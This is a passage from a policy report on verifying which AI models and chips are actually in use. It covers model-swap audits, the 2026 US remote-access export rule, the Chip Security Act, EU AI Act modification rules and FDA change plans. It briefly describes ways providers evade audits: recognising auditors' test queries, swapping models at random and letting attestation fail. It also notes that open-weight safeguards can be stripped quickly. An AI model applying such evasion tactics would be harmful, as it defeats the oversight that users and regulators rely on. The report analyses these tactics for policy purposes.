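| Zero-knowledge proof with each answer | Yes, above the proof's tolerance | Cheat below the tolerance |

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists recognising an auditor's benchmark questions and swapping models at random among the practical attacks on audits. Miao and colleagues accept that a relay could recognise their questions too, since a request to pick a colour, sent 50 times, is not much like a hospital's usual requests. Providers can also make monitoring harder without cheating. In September 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that OpenAI had started refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, so their one-token check no longer worked there.

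Re-running avoids the problem of recognition because the hospital can choose which discharge letters to check after the company has written them. The company therefore has to use the right model for nearly all of the letters or accept a growing risk of being caught. However, the hospital needs to save each prompt, answer and seed, and detection comes too late for patients whose letters the cheaper model has already written.

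Attested inference can prevent the first bad answer if the hospital's software sends nothing until it has checked a report. If the software falls back to unverified requests whenever a report is missing or late, the company can switch models by letting the attestation service fail. Apple's phones have no such fallback, because a server without a matching report never receives a key.

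## What does the law require when a certified chip or model changes?

Apple can shut out a changed server because its phones send data only to servers that have passed a check. A government can't shut out chips this way once it has allowed their export. It can, however, require whoever has the chips to ask permission before putting them to a new use, and punish owners who don't. The United States began doing this in November 2026 for AI chips whose computing power people rent from abroad.

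### A change of customer as a transfer

Since October 2023, US rules have restricted exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for" a company based in China. The rules did not specify whether this covered a chip in Malaysia whose computing power a Chinese company rented by the hour. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Neither a signed report nor a location check would have revealed these sales.

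BIS responded with a rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the destination is a data centre giving restricted customers access to more than 12 million TPP. A restricted customer is a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

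The rule applies after the sale because the export regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use within the same foreign country, even if nobody moves the item. BIS therefore treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer that needs authorisation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data-centre company that buys chips lawfully and later starts renting them to a large Chinese customer has transferred them under the regulations.

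The licence requirement applies even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It therefore reaches further after a sale than the older duty to correct an outdated export statement, which falls only on the person who made the statement.

### Counting to 12 million

Suppose each of the 1,000 chips has a TPP of 16,000, close to the 15,832 of an H100 or H200. The company's position depends on how many of them it rents to restricted customers.

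| What the company rents out | TPP that counts | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chips to a Chinese company | 11.2 million | No |
| 750 chips to a Chinese company | 12 million | No, because the limit is "more than" 12 million |
| 800 chips to a Chinese company | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 400 chips to a Chinese company, plus 400 at a linked site | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 400 chips to a Chinese company, and 400 to a Singaporean one that is training a model for a Chinese company | 12.8 million | Yes, if the company knows about the training |

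The only difference between the first row and the third is the company's customer list. The chips are unchanged. Each would send the same signed report from the same place, and the laboratory's certificate would still be right about its speed.

Data centres count as "linked" if they share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if the connection is only digital. The company therefore can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between two of its own buildings.

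TPP is a rate, so the limit does not cap the amount of computing a customer can do over time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 700 chips would need

10²⁵ / (700 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 14.3 million seconds, or about 165 days

to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models. A patient Chinese customer could do that without the company needing a licence under section 744.24, while 800 chips rented for one afternoon would cross the line. The limit is still low by recent standards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule replaces, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

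The company must also comply with the 2023 restriction on chips "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says this restriction has always covered a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half the total computing power. If the company has only the 1,000 chips, the 700 used by restricted customers are 70% of the total, so it could breach the 2023 rule while staying under the 2026 limit. To comply with both, it would have to limit restricted customers to 500 chips or add chips for other customers.

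Some of the rule's boundaries depend on what the customer's software does. A data centre can serve a restricted customer without a licence if the customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or other new content don't qualify. An online retailer that used 800 chips to rank products could lose the exclusion by running a chatbot on them. Katten points out that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict the exclusion, since it gives operators who serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

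The rule does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 800 H200s in Texas without triggering section 744.24.

### Notice to the buyer and checks on its customers

Anyone who ships these chips without a licence on or after 19 November must tell the recipient in writing that switching to a restricted use later will require BIS's permission. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). The seller must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

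The notice makes it much harder for a buyer to claim ignorance, though it doesn't itself restrict what the buyer does. This matters because the licence requirement depends on knowledge, and the export regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If the 1,000 chips arrived on 1 March 2026, the data-centre company received no notice because the duty to give one did not yet exist. The licence requirement still applies if the company changes its use of the chips now.

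Under the November rule, BIS also expects sellers to collect information before they ship on how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anybody in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The certification rule that BIS published in the Federal Register in January also relies on the buyer's screening of remote users, but it has the exporter vouch for that screening.

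That presumption applies when the chips are sold. National Law Review advises suppliers to check whether their procedures would detect a change of use after delivery. Katten recommends that data centres, which deal with the renters directly, use customer contracts that forbid resale and use by restricted companies and let the data centre audit customers and suspend or terminate service. If a supplier finds that the company has gone from 700 chips to 800, it can stop selling to the company, stop servicing its chips and contact BIS, but it can't take back chips the company has paid for.

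### Chips already installed

A data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. BIS did not define "significant", but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

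The consequences for a data centre that misses the deadline are less clear. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that such a data centre would face future export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift. Losing access to next year's chips may be a worse threat than a fine to a company that wants them, but a company that already has all the chips it needs could ignore it.

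If BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is correct, some data centres have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS invites them to report themselves. BIS was more lenient in May 2026, in guidance on a related restriction on companies based in China. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), data centres that might have received chips without the necessary licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice".

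The November rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS. If the data-centre company is in Malaysia, it now needs a licence to sell forty chips to a Malaysian neighbour.

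A court might not accept all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such access but has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS's statutory authority for the whole rule is unclear. The Vanguard USA quotes BIS as calling the control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS's argument looks strongest where a chip's owner puts it to a new use, because the definition of a transfer already mentions end use, and weaker if BIS claims to regulate the rental service itself.

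### Bills in Congress

A statute would settle much of that doubt and would be harder for a later administration to remove. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

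The Chip Security Act deals with where chips go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

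Commerce would choose the mechanism. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic site inspections, periodic certifications by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server. These offer very different levels of assurance, since an annual inspection would leave the same gap as the post-shipment visits of twenty years ago, while a location check could run every day. Under the draft, the Act did not direct Commerce to require kill switches or location hardware on the chip.

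The committee's 2026 text also changes what triggers a report. Under the 2025 draft, a licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The 2026 text instead has Commerce write a rule requiring a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. If forty chips stopped responding and nobody knew where they were, the company would have to report them under the 2026 text once that time had passed, whereas under the 2025 draft it could have waited until it obtained such information.

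Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sound practical objection that an owner who knows the schedule of "periodic" inspections can arrange the room beforehand, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could be delayed until December 2027. Commerce would have until December 2028 to study stronger ones and two more years to require them, if it chose to. A register of every exported chip's location and user would also be optional.

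It is now clearer whether chips can comply. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it has since made its own tracking software a condition for many foreign cloud companies.

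The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to attach the act and two other measures to the defence bill. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, also has provisions on remote access by Chinese companies. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

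Opponents worry that conditions that follow a product will hurt its sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues this from experience. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites free of American parts. Chip buyers can now turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. The satellite comparison fits section 744.24, which continues to apply when a foreign manufacturer builds an American chip into its own server. It fits a location check less well, because an honest buyer would hardly notice one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the supporters' view that the United States should export advanced chips only if it can be confident that they won't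 reach the Chinese military.

### Modified models in Europe

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its rule on model weights while tightening its rules on chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced the control, and the November rule deleted it. Weights still matter indirectly under section 744.24, because computing power counts towards the limit if an unrestricted customer uses it to train models for a restricted one. It is not obvious how that applies to a customer who publishes the weights for anyone to download.

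Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

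Whoever makes the substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, as does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the hospital has been using the developer's model to write discharge letters and begins using it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though every hash would still match the 1 March release. Breaching a provider's duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

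General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have their own rules. Their developers must document how they trained the model, among other things, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model in the most capable class.

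If the 1 March release took 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. To reach it, the data-centre company would have to train the model further on its 1,000 chips for nearly 39 days at full speed. Ordinary fine-tuning would use less than a thirtieth of the limit, and quantization involves almost no training. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit.

The test is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small businesses and hobbyists the obligations of AI laboratories. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hossain and colleagues made open models harmful with far less than a third of the original training compute. Even above the limit, the modifier is responsible only for the modification, for example by documenting the new training data.

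The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act's 2024 text applies the rules for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but that may have changed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the date to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need approval, such as medical devices.

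### Approving changes in advance

Repeating an assessment after every significant change makes sense for machines that rarely change, but it discourages improvements to software that its makers retrain several times a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid this problem for medical AI. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new clearance.

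In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of the cases in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. Under that plan, the company could release a retrained version that finds 93% of the cases without raising more false alarms, but not one that finds 88%. A version that also detects tumours would need a new application whatever its score.

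The plan constrains later versions more than a certificate does, because the regulator approves the test they must pass. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in its first assessment.

Both arrangements depend on the manufacturer keeping control of the product and testing it honestly. The FDA does not examine each new version before it reaches patients. The plan would not cover a hospital that retrained the X-ray software itself. The developer of an open-weight model could write a plan for its own updates, but not for changes made by everyone who downloads the model.

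### Certificates for one version

Security certification has the strictest rules on change. Under the FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic devices, a certificate lists the exact hardware and firmware versions that a laboratory tested. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, also certifies a particular version in a particular configuration. If the manufacturer changes the product, the certificate doesn't cover the new version. Minor changes can get a shorter review, while larger ones need more testing. FIPS 140 certificates also expire, normally after five years.

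A certificate that covers only the tested version accurately reflects what the laboratory examined, but it can discourage updates. Suppose the manufacturer finds a security hole in certified firmware version 10 and fixes it in version 11, which isn't yet certified. A customer required to use certified firmware must choose between keeping the certificate and fixing the hole until version 11 is certified. By then the hole is public, because the manufacturer has announced the fix.

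A GPU could make such certificates much easier to use, because its signed report includes its firmware version and measurements. The hospital's software could compare these with the certified ones before each job and refuse any other version, so the hospital would not need an inspector to tell it that the certificate no longer applied. The law would still have to settle whether it is better to run certified firmware with a known security hole or patched firmware without a certificate.

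### Where liability runs out

A legal duty works on people who have something to lose and expect to get caught. BIS applies its rules to American chips wherever they are, but a data-centre company in Southeast Asia may have no staff or assets in the United States. One of the three people charged in the Supermicro case has not appeared in court. BIS can put foreign companies on its list of restricted organisations, and under the November rule the government may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion, possibly with import restrictions. These measures would also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong.

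Proving a breach is harder still. To show that the data-centre company has gone from 700 chips to 800, BIS needs records of who rented what, which the company itself keeps. Signed reports and location checks would not help. The customer may also have given a false identity, or be a newly registered firm whose papers don't show its Chinese parent.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated data centres, for a total of 22.4 million TPP. If it connected the two sets of chips for one training run, the sites might well count as linked, since a digital link is enough. But neither operator could see the other half of the job, so neither would know that it needed a licence. Only BIS could match the two rentals, and only if it had both customer lists.

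Each company that passes the chips on under the November rule has to warn the next one that they carry conditions, but a thief or smuggler won't. The fifth owner of a second-hand server may therefore not know about them. Computing power changes hands even more easily than chips do. The data-centre company may rent 800 chips to a broker, who rents them to a software firm, whose real customer is in Shenzhen. Katten cites opaque resellers and brokers as a reason to look again at whether a project needs a licence.

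Open weights are the hardest case, because the person who changes them may be anonymous. Anyone can download the 1 March release, remove its safeguards in a day or two and publish the result under a pseudonym. A lineage test could show that the copy came from the developer's model, but not who altered it. The European compute test would usually not make that person a provider, and a regulator could not fine someone it cannot identify. The developer would not normally become the provider of the altered copy either, although its own release remains subject to the Act. If the data-centre company then sells answers from that copy to the hospital, a regulator or a patient harmed by one of the answers would probably have to start with the company, as the first identifiable party in the chain.
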